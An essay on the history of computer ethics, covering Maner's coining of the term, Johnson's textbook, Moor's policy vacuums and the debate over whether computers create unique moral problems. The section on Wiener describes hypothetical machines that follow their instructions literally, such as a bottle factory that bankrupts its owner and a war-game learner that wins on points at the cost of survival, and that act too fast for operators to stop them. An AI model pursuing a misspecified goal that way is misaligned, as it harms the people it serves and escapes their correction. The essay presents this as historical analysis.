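# Computer ethics: how Walter Maner named the field, and what it passed on to AI ethics

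## How computer ethics got its name

Computer ethics is the branch of applied ethics concerned with moral problems that computers create or change, such as who should be able to open a file containing a patient's diagnosis. Applied ethics applies moral philosophy to practical questions in a particular area, such as medicine or business. The American philosopher Walter Maner says he coined the name "computer ethics" in 1976. In 1985 the philosopher James Moor wrote the field's best-known theoretical paper, and Deborah Johnson, also a philosopher, published its first major textbook. Several of the field's early subjects, such as privacy and responsibility for automated decisions, now also belong to AI ethics, the study of moral questions that artificial intelligence raises.

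The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics*, an entry by the philosopher Terrell Bynum, lists two other meanings of the name. Some people used it for applying traditional moral theories, such as utilitarianism, to cases that involve computers. Others meant the professional ethics of people who work in computing and follow its codes of practice. Moor (1985), in *What Is Computer Ethics?*, used the name more broadly, to include both analyzing "the nature and social impact of computer technology" and making policies for its use.

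### Maner's course and the Starter Kit

In 1976 Maner was teaching medical ethics at Old Dominion University in Virginia. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he noticed that the problems in his course often became more complicated or changed significantly when computers were involved. Sometimes computers seemed to him to create new problems. He concluded that there should be a new branch of applied ethics, alongside medical and business ethics, to study ethical problems "aggravated, transformed or created by computer technology".

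The three verbs differ in strength. A computer aggravates a problem such as embezzlement when it lets the thief steal more, or steal from home. In *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology*, Maner (1996) gives encryption as an example of transformation: people used to worry that privacy was eroding, then began to worry that any criminal with a computer could have too much of it. A created problem is one that would never have arisen without computers, and Johnson disagreed with Maner about whether any exist. By 1996 Maner had narrowed his definition and no longer thought that problems which computers merely aggravate deserved special status.

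Maner considered calling the field "information ethics". Bynum (2015), in *Notes to Computer and Information Ethics*, explains that he decided against it because he was designing a course for computer science students and was mainly interested in the use of computers. In the late 1980s, Robert Hauptman began to use the name with a much broader meaning. The *Journal of Information Ethics*, which Hauptman founded in 1992, mostly covered the concerns of librarians and journalists.

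Maner gives a chronology in a footnote to the 1996 article. By the fall of 1977 he was ready to create a curriculum, and soon afterwards he began teaching one of the first university courses devoted entirely to computer ethics. In 1978 he promoted the subject at national conferences and self-published a *Starter Kit* for other teachers. Helvetia Press and a national resource center for philosophy teaching republished it as a monograph in 1980, with Bynum's help.

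The kit included a rationale for teaching such a course, course descriptions for university catalogs, a list of objectives and some teaching tips. It also discussed privacy and confidentiality, computer crime, computer decisions, dependence on technology and professional codes of ethics.

Accounts of its reception differ. Bynum writes that the press distributed the kit widely in the early 1980s and that Maner's efforts introduced a number of philosophers and computer scientists to the subject. Maner remembers having trouble convincing anyone in 1976 that computer ethics was "anything other than an oxymoron". Even after the kit came out, he says, neither philosophers nor computer scientists as a group took an interest, and the subject survived as "an underground movement within the American Association of Philosophy Teachers". Many colleges may have received the kit without teaching from it.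 In *A Discipline in its Infancy*, an article for the *Dallas Morning News*, Bynum (1982) mentioned people or courses at four institutions and "a handful of others", which fits Maner's recollection fairly well.

### Who used the term first

The evidence for 1976 is thin. Maner's statement that he coined the term that year appeared in print twenty years later. Bynum's histories support him, but Bynum came to the subject through one of Maner's workshops in 1978, so he is not an independent witness to events in 1976. His wording also varies. His older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Computer Ethics*, says Maner began using the term "in the mid 1970s". Bynum (2000), in *A Very Short History of Computer Ethics*, writes that Maner "dubbed" the field computer ethics and that the term was not "in common use" before him, which leaves open the possibility that someone had used it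 earlier. The 1982 newspaper article, which is much closer to the events, discusses Maner's views on encryption but does not credit him with the name.

In *The History of Digital Ethics*, Müller (2022) says Johnson was probably the first to use the term "computer ethics". Her article "Computer Ethics: New Study Area for Engineering Science Students" appeared in the magazine *Professional Engineer* in 1978. Müller compares it with Maner's *Starter Kit*, which he dates to 1980, putting Johnson two years ahead. He does not count the version that Maner self-published in 1978. If that version is counted, the two were months apart at most, and it is unclear who was first.

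Johnson also taught in Maner's philosophy department at Old Dominion. She became interested in his proposed field while he was developing the course, and argued with him about individual cases. If Maner had been using the phrase around the department since 1976, it would be unsurprising for Johnson to use it in the title of a 1978 article. But the phrase could just as easily have come up in their conversations, with neither able to say later who used it first. Johnson's article is direct evidence only of who printed the phrase first. Maner probably did coin the name for the field, since nobody has offered a rival account of 1976, but his claim depends on memory.

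Neither Müller nor Bynum cites a printed use of "computer ethics" from before 1978. An earlier one may well exist, because the phrase joins two ordinary words and a writer could use it without any philosophical project in mind. In August 1980 a New Zealand newspaper ran the headline *High computer ethics hacked* (the last word is probably a scanning error for "backed") above a report on a society whose members had to subscribe to a code of ethics. "Computer ethics" there just means good conduct among computer people. A similar headline from 1970 would predate both Maner's and Johnson's printed uses, but it would not show that anyone had proposed a new branch of applied ethics.

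### Rules for computer professionals

Computer professionals were already writing rules for their own conduct in the 1960s. Müller reports that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the American society for computer scientists, adopted "Guidelines for Professional Conduct in Information Processing" in 1966. Around the same time, Donn Parker of SRI International, a research institute in California, was collecting examples of computer crime and other misconduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Ethics* quotes his impression that "when people entered the computer center they left their ethics at the door". Parker published "Rules of Ethics in Information Processing" in the ACM's journal in 1968, then led the work on a fuller code of professional conduct, which the ACM adopted in 1973.

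In 1977 Parker tested how professionals judged such conduct. He asked people from various fields, most of them computer professionals, to evaluate 47 short hypothetical cases. In one, a police file clerk regularly sends a company the arrest records of its new employees as a favor. Nine of the 33 people who analyzed the case thought disclosing the records raised no ethical issue.

Maner retells this study, but he objected when teachers concluded from such findings that a course in computer ethics should train students to accept the norms of their profession. He called that indoctrination, even if the norms were reasonable. He wanted a field "worthy of study in its own right", in which students reason about problems and may reach unwelcome conclusions. Parker's rules and the ACM guidelines therefore preceded Maner's course but were not an early version of it. Müller still treats professional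 ethics as the forerunner of computer ethics, and he is clearly right in one respect, since Maner's kit included codes of ethics among its topics.

### Norbert Wiener

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote about the moral consequences of computing well before Maner named the field. During the Second World War, Wiener helped to develop an anti-aircraft cannon that could shoot down fast planes. One part of the system had to track the plane and predict its path, then pass the result to another part, which fired the shells. This problem led Wiener and his colleagues to cybernetics, the study of systems that use the results of their actions to correct what they do next. In his 1948 book *Cybernetics*, he described the fast computer as an ideal central nervous system for automatic machinery, with enormous potential "for good and for evil". His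 MIT colleague Joseph Weizenbaum published another early classic, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, in the year Maner named the field.

Wiener's ethics are mostly in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954). He starts from physiology, arguing that an insect's rigid body limits its intelligence, whereas a human being is built for learning and may spend almost half a lifetime at it. He also regards a person as a pattern of information that persists while the matter in the body changes, much as a whirlpool persists in a river. Bynum takes this to mean that the purpose of human life is to flourish as information-processing creatures, by learning, making choices and acting on them. People can do so in many ways, for example as nurses, scientists, musicians or tradesmen.

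To flourish in this way people need freedom, and they need a society. Wiener therefore set out principles of justice for societies to follow. He did not name them, and the labels here are Bynum's:

- Freedom: each person should be at liberty to develop their human possibilities in full.
- Equality: what is just between A and B remains just if A and B change places.
- Benevolence: the good will between people should have no limits short of those of humanity itself.
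- Minimum infringement of freedom: when a community or state has to compel people, it should not restrict their freedom more than necessary.

### The purpose put into the machine

Wiener's warning about machines and their purposes, which AI researchers later took up, comes from a lecture he gave in Chicago in December 1959. *Science* printed it the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener begins by rejecting the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what somebody put into it, and the inference that its makers can therefore always step in and change what it does.

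Wiener's counterexample is a program that plays checkers. The simplest such program scores each possible move using fixed weights for things like the pieces gained and their mobility. A learning program also pauses to review past games, works out which weights would have best matched the wins, and continues playing with those. Wiener reports that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them. The designer no longer understood many of the steps behind the machine's moves.

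Speed makes this dangerous because even if people can in principle work out what a machine is doing, they may do so only after it has finished. An off switch helps only if the operator knows in time that something is going wrong. Wiener compares the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who cannot stand up, even if his muscles are sound, because he cannot sense the position of his body.

Wiener then warns that a machine may carry out its instructions literally and produce a result nobody wanted. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for the death of his son in factory machinery. Wiener's industrial version is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner by making bottles that nobody will buy. His military version is a machine that learns from a war game and wins on points at the cost of national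 survival. If a machine acts too fast and irrevocably for people to interrupt it, he concludes, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written a famous checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are, in his view, the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer supplied. Samuel thought that anyone who denied this had to believe either that magic exists or that human will is an illusion.

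This is a fair reply to parts of the article. Wiener compares intelligent machines to clever slaves who end up dominating their masters, and that comparison is hard to sustain if machines have no will. But the bottle factory example does not depend on machines having a will. The problem there is the owner's instruction, which the factory carries out exactly. Even if Samuel is right about where a machine's intentions come from, Wiener's warning still stands, because a programmer's rules can have results that the programmer neither foresaw nor wanted.

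Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described AI as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commented on a much calmer paper that Wiener had written in 1952. In that paper, Wiener expected computers to remain far simpler than the brain and saw in them only the dangers of "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel mostly liked the paper but noted that it badly underestimated the computer. He said Wiener later developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with automation, and judged those fears largely unjustified.

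The fears were older than Samuel suggests. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* describes an essay that Wiener drafted for *The New York Times* in 1949 and never saw published there. In it, Wiener already uses the genie and the monkey's paw, and predicts that machines will do what people ask of them instead of what people ought to ask. Samuel also argues, correctly, that computers had done a great deal of good by 1981. But people could stop those computers, so their record is little evidence about the machines Wiener worried about, which people could not stop in time.

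### Whether Wiener founded the field

In his short history of 2000, Bynum writes that Wiener founded computer ethics during the Second World War. Yet Bynum's own encyclopedia entry says that Maner did not know of Wiener's work on the subject in 1976. This admission counts against Bynum's thesis, so there is little reason to doubt it. He also grants that Wiener apparently never thought of himself as creating a branch of ethics, and that the area went almost undeveloped until the mid-1960s. Bynum seems to have come late to the idea that Wiener was the founder, since his 1982 article presents computer ethics as a new discipline and does not mention Wiener.

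Maner had his definition and his plan for a course before he knew what Wiener had written. This makes Wiener's case different from that of Gregor Mendel, who is considered the founder of genetics even though biologists ignored his experiments for more than thirty years. The geneticists who rediscovered Mendel's work then built on his laws.

Bynum is also partly responsible for the resemblance between Wiener's work and later computer ethics. He credits Wiener with a method in four steps: identify the ethical question, clear up any vague ideas, apply the society's existing rules if they are acceptable, and turn to the purpose of life and the principles of justice if those rules don't settle the question. Wiener never wrote this method down. Bynum infers it from how Wiener handles particular problems, and says he is borrowing Moor's terms from 1985 to describe it.

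Wiener was the first major thinker in the area, and his analysis of badly specified purposes goes deeper than anything in the early professional codes. The academic field, with its name, courses and teaching materials, started with Maner and the people he recruited or argued with. Maner knew of Wiener's work by 1996, when he cited the *Science* article and remarked that Wiener would be pleased to see his work "bearing late fruit". Bynum thinks "information ethics" is the best name for what Wiener founded, and that computer ethics is only one part of it.

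## Whether computers create new moral problems

Maner and Johnson's arguments over individual cases at Old Dominion grew into the uniqueness debate about whether computers create new moral problems or only new versions of old ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Johnson accepted from the start that computers changed old problems in interesting ways, but she did not believe they had produced any wholly new ones. Maner set out his side in a 1995 keynote lecture, which became his 1996 article, and other philosophers then joined the debate.

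Maner thought the future of computer ethics depended on whether computers create new moral problems. He thought the field could last only if it had a domain of its own, distinct from moral education and from every other kind of applied ethics.

### Maner's argument

Maner distinguishes two views. On the weaker view, computers have transformed some moral issues so much that people should study them separately in their new form. On the stronger view, computers also create new issues that do not come up anywhere else. He thinks the weaker view is enough to justify the field, but he spends most of the article on the stronger one.

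He ranks six reasons for studying computer ethics, from weakest to strongest:

1. It will make people behave like responsible professionals.
2. It will teach them to avoid computer abuse and catastrophes.
3. Computers keep creating situations that no adequate rule covers, which Moor calls policy vacuums.
4. Computers permanently transform some moral issues.
5. Computers create new moral issues.
6. The new and transformed issues are numerous and coherent enough to define a field.

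Maner rejects the appeal to professional behavior as a reason to study computer ethics, because knowing what is right does not reliably make people do it. At worst, he argues, the appeal is a cover for the indoctrination he objected to. His example is Donald Gotterbarn, who helped write the ACM's 1992 code of ethics and had listed the "socialization" of students into professional norms as a goal of teaching. Maner asks readers to imagine a college course on sexual relationships that socialized students into "high standards" of conduct and discredited anyone who departed from them. The line between teaching and indoctrination is harder to draw than he suggests. A medical school that teaches students to keep patients' secrets also passes on a norm, but few people would call that indoctrination if the students may question it.

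Maner is also unpersuaded by collections of computer disasters. They show students what to avoid but not what to do, and many of the disasters were accidents, which offer little guidance for deliberate conduct. He accepts that policy vacuums could justify a discipline, although its subject matter would keep changing. He mentions a coherent field only as a hope, because after fifteen years nobody had assembled enough core issues to define one. When he revised the article as *Is Computer Ethics Unique?* in 1999, he kept this admission but changed "fifteen" to "twenty".

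Most of the article therefore defends the claim that computers create new issues. Maner calls a moral problem unique to computer ethics if it meets three conditions:

- Computer technology has a primary and essential part in it.
- It exploits some property that only computers have.
- It would not have arisen without the essential involvement of computers.

He lets the last condition vary in strength. He claims that some of his example problems would not have arisen at all, and claims only that others would not have arisen in their present, highly altered form.

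Maner tests whether computers are essential to a problem by looking for a satisfactory analogy that involves a non-computing machine. The analogy must let people readily transfer their moral intuitions to the case in question. People normally deal with unfamiliar problems by comparing them to familiar ones. If no comparison works, Maner argues, they have to discover new moral values and formulate new principles.

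### The hospital's calendar and the copied program

Maner's first example is a hospital computer system in Washington, D.C., that broke down on September 19, 1989. The system stored each date as the number of days since January 1, 1900, in a 16-bit word, a string of sixteen binary digits. Sixteen digits allow 65,536 combinations, but computers commonly use half of them for negative numbers, so the largest number that fits is 32,767. On September 19 the count reached 32,768, which corrupted the stored value and brought down the entire system. The staff had to work by hand for a long time.

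A car's odometer can overflow in the same way, returning to zero when it passes 99,999.9 miles. This also has a moral side, because some used-car dealers have used a small motor to run the gauge past its limit and hide a car's mileage. But Maner finds the analogy unsatisfactory, because the car still runs. To match the hospital's computer, the engine, brakes and wheels would all have to stop working when the odometer rolled over. Little else in a car depends on the odometer, whereas a computer's words are embedded in interdependent systems, so a single corrupted word can crash the whole machine. Maner says there is no non-computer analogy for such a catastrophic failure.

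Another of his examples is perfect copying. A computer can copy a program exactly and then check the copy against the original bit by bit. Someone can therefore "steal" the program while its owner still has it, and both copies work equally well. An administrator at Brown University reportedly called software piracy "ethically indistinguishable from shoplifting or theft". Maner replies that it makes a moral difference whether the owner loses anything. He rejects photocopying as an analogy because photocopies get worse with each generation.

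Maner gives six more examples. In one, a bank's programmer takes half a cent a month from each of 100,000 accounts and makes $6,000 a year, although no customer loses enough to care about. Another concerns old records that nobody can read because the software for them is obsolete. Maner concedes that the loss of records is as old as civilization and that this example mainly supports his weaker view.

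### Johnson's textbook and her new species

By the early 1980s Johnson had moved to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, where she won a grant to prepare teaching materials on computer ethics. She turned them into *Computer Ethics* (1985), writing on the first page that computers pose "new versions of standard moral problems and moral dilemmas". Its topics included the ownership of software, privacy, the responsibilities of computer professionals and the fair distribution of technology and power. Later editions added hacking, computers for people with disabilities, and the internet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the book quickly became the main text for university courses in English-speaking countries and set the field's research agenda for more than a decade.

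Johnson developed this idea in a chapter for the third edition, also published separately as *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*. She compares moral issues to biological classes. The genus is a familiar moral category, such as privacy, harm or property, and a computer problem is a new species within it. She argues that people could not recognize an issue as moral unless it had some connection with moral ideas they already held. For example, people would call the strange behavior of creatures from outer space wrong only if it resembled something like killing or lying.

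Johnson does not think people can simply apply the old rules. When lawyers first had to decide who could own software, they did not know what kind of thing it was. A program might be the expression of an idea, which copyright covers, or a process for changing the inside of a machine, or even a series of mental steps, which a person could in principle go through in their head and which nobody should own. Johnson says there was no right answer for them to find, and that policy makers partly made software what it is by deciding how to treat it. She also warns that people who always extend existing rules assume those rules were already ideal. Many early programmers hoped to make software available to everyone, since the owner of the original loses nothing when someone copies it.

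On this account, copying a program belongs to the genus of property problems. It is a new species because software is so easy to reproduce, and because before computers nobody would have thought a sequence of ones and zeros could be worth owning. Johnson does not discuss the hospital case, but her account fits it easily. Its genus is putting people at risk, and it is a new species because one number can stop a whole hospital system, perhaps years after the programmer has left.

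Johnson later conceded a point to Maner. Computers, she writes, change the "instrumentation" of human action, meaning the physical events that make up an act. It hardly matters morally whether someone writes a paper with a pencil, a typewriter or a computer. But a person alone in a room can now press a few keys and launch a virus that disrupts thousands of lives, an act she says was not even comprehensible before computers. Other acts have changed without being new. Spoken words normally vanish, while the same words in an email last until someone makes an effort to delete them. She still holds that the resulting issues are new species of old ones and do not require new moral theories.

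After this concession, Johnson's position is very close to Maner's weaker view. Johnson and Maner both think computers have altered old issues enough to make the old rules hard to apply, and want people to study the results. The stronger view remains in dispute.

### Whether a unique machine makes a unique problem

Herman Tavani, a philosopher at Rivier College in New Hampshire, thinks Maner's stronger view rests on a fallacy. Course notes from WelTec, a New Zealand polytechnic, summarize his objection. Even if certain issues did not exist before computers and could not have existed without them, it does not follow that any of them is unique as an ethical issue, because the technology may be the only unique part. Cars show why this is right. Hit-and-run driving could not exist before cars, but the duty to help someone you have injured is much older.

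Maner's search for analogies is meant to close this gap, and would if he searched fairly. In the 1996 article he considers mechanical adding machines, a much closer analogy than the odometer. They overflow too, and accountants who used them probably sometimes produced totals too large for the machine to store. Maner dismisses the comparison on the grounds that adding machines are themselves primitive computers. This makes his test far too easy to pass, since the more a machine resembles a computer in the relevant way, the more reason he has to disqualify it.

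Maner is also inconsistent about what a computer is. Earlier in the article he limits his claims to networked machines that run stored programs, and an adding machine has no stored program. If adding and carrying digits is enough to make a machine a computer, the odometer should be one too. Maner may have sensed the difficulty, because he adds that even if the adding machine is a fair analogy, computers have radically changed the form and scope of the problem, but this is only the weaker view. The 1999 version keeps the odometer and leaves out the adding machine, which removes the objection without answering it.

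The hospital example has a good analogy without a computer. When a hospital's main power supply fails, equipment all over the building stops and the staff have to manage without it. People's moral intuitions carry over easily from one case to the other. The hospital should have had a backup, and anyone who knowingly installed a supply that would fail on a particular date would be to blame. The 16-bit limit was also a design choice. With a 32-bit word, the count would have lasted nearly six million years. The moral question is whether the people who designed and ran the system took reasonable care, and engineers faced that question long before 1989.

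Pirated books are also a better comparison for copied software than photocopies are. A pirate printer who resets a novel without errors has everything of value in the original text, and the author still has the manuscript. Computers made such copying almost free and possible for anyone, which is a very large change. But authors and publishers were already arguing over what a copier owes to someone who has lost only a sale.

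Maner's most ambitious example concerns moral theory. A missing hyphen in a rocket's guidance program forced controllers to destroy a Venus probe worth $18.5 million. Maner argues that because tiny changes in software can have enormous effects, utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, cannot predict those effects by analogy with other machines. But small acts can have enormous effects without computers, as when a dropped match burns down a forest. Computers make this old difficulty for utilitarians worse, and Maner himself had stopped counting problems that computers merely aggravate.

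Himma (2007), in *Foundational issues in information ethics*, separates four claims that people might be making when they call computer ethics unique:

- Some acts involving computers do not fit the basic moral concepts, such as obligatory, permissible and good.
- Existing moral theories do not cover some computer problems, so even a perfectly intelligent observer could not use them to find the answer.
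- Existing theories may cover these problems, but people lack the analogies that would show them how.
- Computers have moral properties that no other non-living artifact has, such as some form of personhood.

Kenneth Himma, a philosopher at Seattle Pacific University, quickly rejects the claim about basic concepts and reads Maner as making the claim about analogies. This reading is generous to Maner, whose conclusion that people must find new values and principles sounds more like the claim about theories. A missing analogy cannot establish the claim about theories, because even without a comparison, a utilitarian can estimate the harm that copying software does, and a follower of Kant can ask whether the copier is treating the author merely as a means.

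The debate also lasted so long because there is no agreed way to count problems. The same case can raise the question "May I copy this program?", which nobody could have asked in 1900, and the much older question "May I use someone's work without paying?" Johnson's argument about the creatures from space nearly guarantees her conclusion, because if people recognize moral issues only by their likeness to familiar ones, any issue that computers raise will count as a version of an old one. It is more useful to ask whether existing theories can settle the new cases. Johnson has the better argument on that point, since none of Maner's eight examples clearly requires a new principle.

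Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, both then at Oxford, thought neither side was right. Their paper *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics* (2002) sorts the literature into five positions, the last of which is their own.

| Position | Main claim | A difficulty that Floridi and Sanders raise |
|---|---|---|
| No resolution | Computer ethics has no foundation, and its dilemmas have no solution | People's disagreement about a question does not show that it has no answer |
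| Professional (Gotterbarn) | Computer ethics is the professional ethics of computing | Privacy and access to information concern everyone |
| Radical (Maner) | Computers raise unique issues that need a unique approach | None of the examples is uncontroversially unique |
| Conservative (Johnson) | Traditional theories can deal with new species of old issues | It does not determine which traditional theory to use |
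| Innovative (information ethics) | Computer ethics can contribute a new general theory to ethics | The theory is too abstract to solve specific problems directly |

They also find a logical error in Maner's case for the field. He says a separate field must have a unique domain, then tries to show that computer ethics has one. But having a unique domain may not be enough to make it a separate field. They also doubt that any important moral issue is unique to computing, since none is unique to medicine or business.

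Floridi and Sanders are less convincing when they object to Johnson. She does not choose between utilitarianism and its rivals, as they say, but people who work in medical ethics also disagree about moral theory and still make progress on consent and confidentiality. Floridi and Sanders also complain that she asks what ethics can do for computer ethics but never what computer ethics can do for ethics. In reply, they propose information ethics, a theory in which everything that exists counts as information and deserves at least some moral respect. The failure of a hospital's calendar does not show that this theory is needed, whatever its merits.

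### Why there is no locomotive ethics

Maner ends the 1996 article with a puzzle from Gotterbarn's work. The printing press, the locomotive, the telephone and the tractor all changed society, yet nobody studies locomotive ethics or tractor ethics, so why should there be computer ethics? Maner does not answer, and his 1999 revision omits the puzzle.

In the early 1990s Gotterbarn proposed narrowing the subject, arguing that computer ethics made sense only if it was about actions that computer professionals control. This gives the field a clear subject, much as medical ethics deals with what doctors owe their patients. But it leaves out people who aren't computer professionals, such as an employer who reads the staff's email or a student who copies a program.

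Jason (1990) had already given a harsher answer in *On the Nonexistence of Computer Ethics*, arguing that computers merely prompt philosophical questions that something else could have prompted just as well. He imagines a software bug that gives a cancer patient an overdose of radiation, for which the hospital, the computer company and the programmer might each be to blame. He compares this to a parked car that rolls over a bystander because its emergency brake was badly designed. The owner, the dealer or the manufacturer might be liable, but nobody concludes that philosophers should write about automobile ethics. Jason considers both questions of liability purely legal.

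The car is an excellent analogy and meets both of Maner's requirements. The questions it raises are not purely legal, though, because legislators deciding who should pay for such accidents need reasons, some of which are moral. Jason's argument would also do away with medical ethics, since a drug trial raises only questions about consent that could come up elsewhere. Jason might accept this result, as he is skeptical about applied ethics in general.

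John Weckert, an Australian computer ethicist, gives a simpler answer in the introduction to his anthology *Computer Ethics* (Weckert, 2007). He agrees that spying on someone through a telescope does not belong to "telescope ethics", and that stealing a computer is not an issue in computer ethics. But he argues that a field can form around a group of important problems even if none of them is new in kind, as environmental ethics and media ethics did. People could also create a field of automobile ethics if they thought it worthwhile.

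Weckert's answer removes the main reason for caring whether Maner's examples are unique. But it requires the problems to form a cluster, and Maner was already worried about that. *The Handbook of Information and Computer Ethics* (Himma and Tavani, 2008) covers the field in 27 chapters, on subjects as far apart as plagiarism, genetic information and cyber conflict. In her foreword, Johnson praised the book for trying to keep the field whole when it was under pressure to split into specialties.

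The fourth edition of Johnson's textbook treats computers as one technology among others. In its opening chapter, *Introduction to Sociotechnical Computer Ethics*, Johnson and Miller point out that organ transplants and workplace drug tests also gave people new choices before there were rules for them. They treat the ethics of information technology as a subfield of ethics, worth separate study because different technologies affect people's lives differently. This doesn't explain why computers have occupied so many more philosophers than locomotives have. The most likely reason is that the same computer can do very different jobs, such as keeping a hospital's calendar or moving money between bank accounts, while a locomotive just pulls trains. Moor had based his 1985 theory on that versatility.

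## Why computers leave gaps in the rules, and what they should not decide

In *What Is Computer Ethics?*, Moor defines the field to include both analyzing computer technology and making policies for its use. He counts software and networks as part of the technology, and the policies may be one person's or a whole society's.

Moor then argues that computers are more revolutionary than other useful machines because they are logically malleable, meaning that people can shape them to do any activity that they can describe as inputs, outputs and the logical operations connecting them. They aren't revolutionary just because they are cheap and common, since pencils are too, or because they keep improving, since electric can openers do too. Programmers can change a computer's operations and let its internal states stand for anything they like, such as a salary or a vote. Moor considers arithmetic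 only one interpretation of what the machine does, and says that its two basic states could just as well be "yin" and "yang" as 0 and 1. Someone who instead regards computers as big calculators might give scientific work priority over word processing.

From this he builds an argument for the importance of the field:

1. Because computers are logically malleable, people will use them for an enormous range of activities.
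2. This use will transform many activities and institutions.
3. The changes will leave policy vacuums, where people lack adequate rules, and conceptual muddles, where they are unsure what kind of thing they are dealing with.
4. These vacuums and muddles are the basic problems of computer ethics, so the field has great practical importance.

For Moor, computers transform an institution when they change its basic nature or purpose. Elections are his best example. At first people asked how efficiently computers could count votes. In the 1984 presidential election, American television networks used computers to announce the winner while people in more than half the states were still voting. An early announcement may affect who votes, so people now had to ask what a fair election was.

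Moor moves too quickly from malleability to widespread use. The computers of the 1950s were already malleable, but few organizations had one because they cost so much. Moor counts low prices among the "enabling conditions" of the computer revolution, yet he also writes that malleability "assures" the enormous use of computers. The flaw hardly mattered in 1985, when prices had fallen and computers were spreading anyway.

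### What kind of thing a program is

Moor's main example of a conceptual muddle is who can own software, a question Johnson also discusses. Suppose a company writes a program for sorting bank records, and a rival starts selling one that does the same job. If a program is an idea or an algorithm, nobody owns it and the rival has done nothing wrong. If it is the expression of an idea, copyright traditionally protects it, so the rival may not copy the company's code but may write its own. If it is a process, a patent could stop the rival even if the rival's programmers never saw the original.

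People therefore have to settle what a program is before they can write a sensible rule. Their answer also partly determines the facts, because two programs with different code might count as the same process but as two separate expressions. The theft of an office computer raises no such problem, because everyone knows what a stolen machine is and which rule applies.

*Reason, Relativity, and Responsibility in Computer Ethics*, a lecture Moor gave in 1996 and printed in 1998, describes how American law dealt with the question. Early in the twentieth century, an attempt to copyright piano rolls failed because people could not read them. In the 1960s programmers submitted printouts of their programs, which people could read, although they wanted to protect the version inside the machine. The law eventually expanded to cover that version too. Moor concludes that Johnson's talk of new species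 within a fixed genus is misleading, because copyright itself had changed: "the novelty of the species sometimes infects the genus". He is right about copyright, but Johnson can accept the point, since she also thinks policy makers partly made software what it is.

### Choosing a policy

Once people know what they are dealing with, they still have to choose a rule. In the same lecture Moor lists some core values that nearly all people share: life, happiness, ability, freedom, knowledge, resources and security. Cultures distribute these goods very differently, but a culture that ignored them completely would not survive. Even a villain values his own life and freedom, so acting ethically also requires respecting the core values of others. Moor suggests that people test a policy by imagining that they might suddenly be subject to it. Someone tempted to sell defective software, for example,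 would not want to buy it.

Moor tries this out on six policies for a website. It could destroy files on a visitor's hard disk, secretly take information from it, leave a cookie (a record of the visitor's preferences) without telling the visitor, leave one and tell the visitor, leave nothing, or let the visitor accept or refuse a cookie. He thinks the first two are plainly unacceptable and the last is best, because the visitor has the knowledge and ability to choose. Others might prefer a site that leaves nothing, because they expect visitors to misunderstand what they are accepting. But whether visitors misunderstand is a factual question that someone can investigate.

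The cookie example is easy because the core values mostly support the same answer. In other cases they often conflict, and Moor doesn't rank them. On free speech online, he suggests investigating whether it destabilizes societies or harms people psychologically. The findings would help, but two people who agree about all the consequences can still disagree about how much freedom to give up for security. Moor accepts that some "residue" of disagreement will remain. His core values are more useful for ruling out bad policies than for choosing among reasonable ones.

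### What users cannot see

Moor's other argument for the field is based on what he calls the invisibility factor. People usually know what goes into a computer and what comes out, but are only dimly aware of what happens in between. This argument does not depend on any prediction about a computer revolution. Moor describes three ways in which this invisibility can matter morally.

Invisible abuse is the deliberate use of these hidden operations to do wrong. When a bank calculates interest, rounding often leaves a fraction of a cent, and one programmer had the computer pay these fractions into his own account. Moor calls this ordinary stealing, but thinks it belongs to computer ethics because people need a policy for detecting it. In another case, a Texas oil company could not understand why it always lost the bidding for leases in Alaska, until it discovered that another bidder was tapping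 its data lines.

Invisible programming values can do harm even if nobody intends it. Like a builder working on a house, a programmer has to decide many things that the specifications leave open. American Airlines' reservation system, SABRE, favored the company's own flights and sometimes suggested one when a better flight was available. Braniff, a competitor, sued, arguing that this bias had contributed to its financial difficulties. Even a programmer who wanted to be fair would have to decide whether to list airlines alphabetically and how many flights to show at once.

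Moor's other example is the simulator that operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant trained on before the 1979 accident there. It could simulate malfunctions that caused other malfunctions, but not independent ones that happened at the same time, which is what the operators then faced. This looks more like a mistaken assumption than a value. Still, deciding which accidents to practice for involves judging which risks people can ignore.

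The third kind is invisible complex calculation, which Moor illustrates with the four color theorem. The theorem states that four colors are enough to color any map so that no two neighboring regions share a color. In 1976 mathematicians at the University of Illinois proved it by dividing the problem into thousands of cases, which took computers more than a thousand hours to work through. A person could check any part of the calculation but not all of it. Machine-checked proof has since removed most of this difficulty. In 2005 the mathematician Georges Gonthier completed a version in which a proof-checking program, Coq, verified every step, so people mainly need to trust the checker and confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem.

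That remedy would not help with Moor's most serious case, using computers to help decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. No proof can show that missiles are really on their way. The computers may be wrong and people may have no time to check, but deciding without computers could be even more dangerous.

### Whether the rules are really missing

Maner saw two difficulties with policy vacuums. They are temporary, because people eventually write the missing rule, and sometimes no rule is missing but existing rules clash.

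Moor has a good answer to the point about time. Because computers are malleable, people keep finding new uses for them, and a new use can reopen a question that seemed settled. Each gap may close while others open. He grants that medicine has such gaps too, for example over brain-dead patients, and claims only that computing has more of them. This is plausible, although he doesn't count them.

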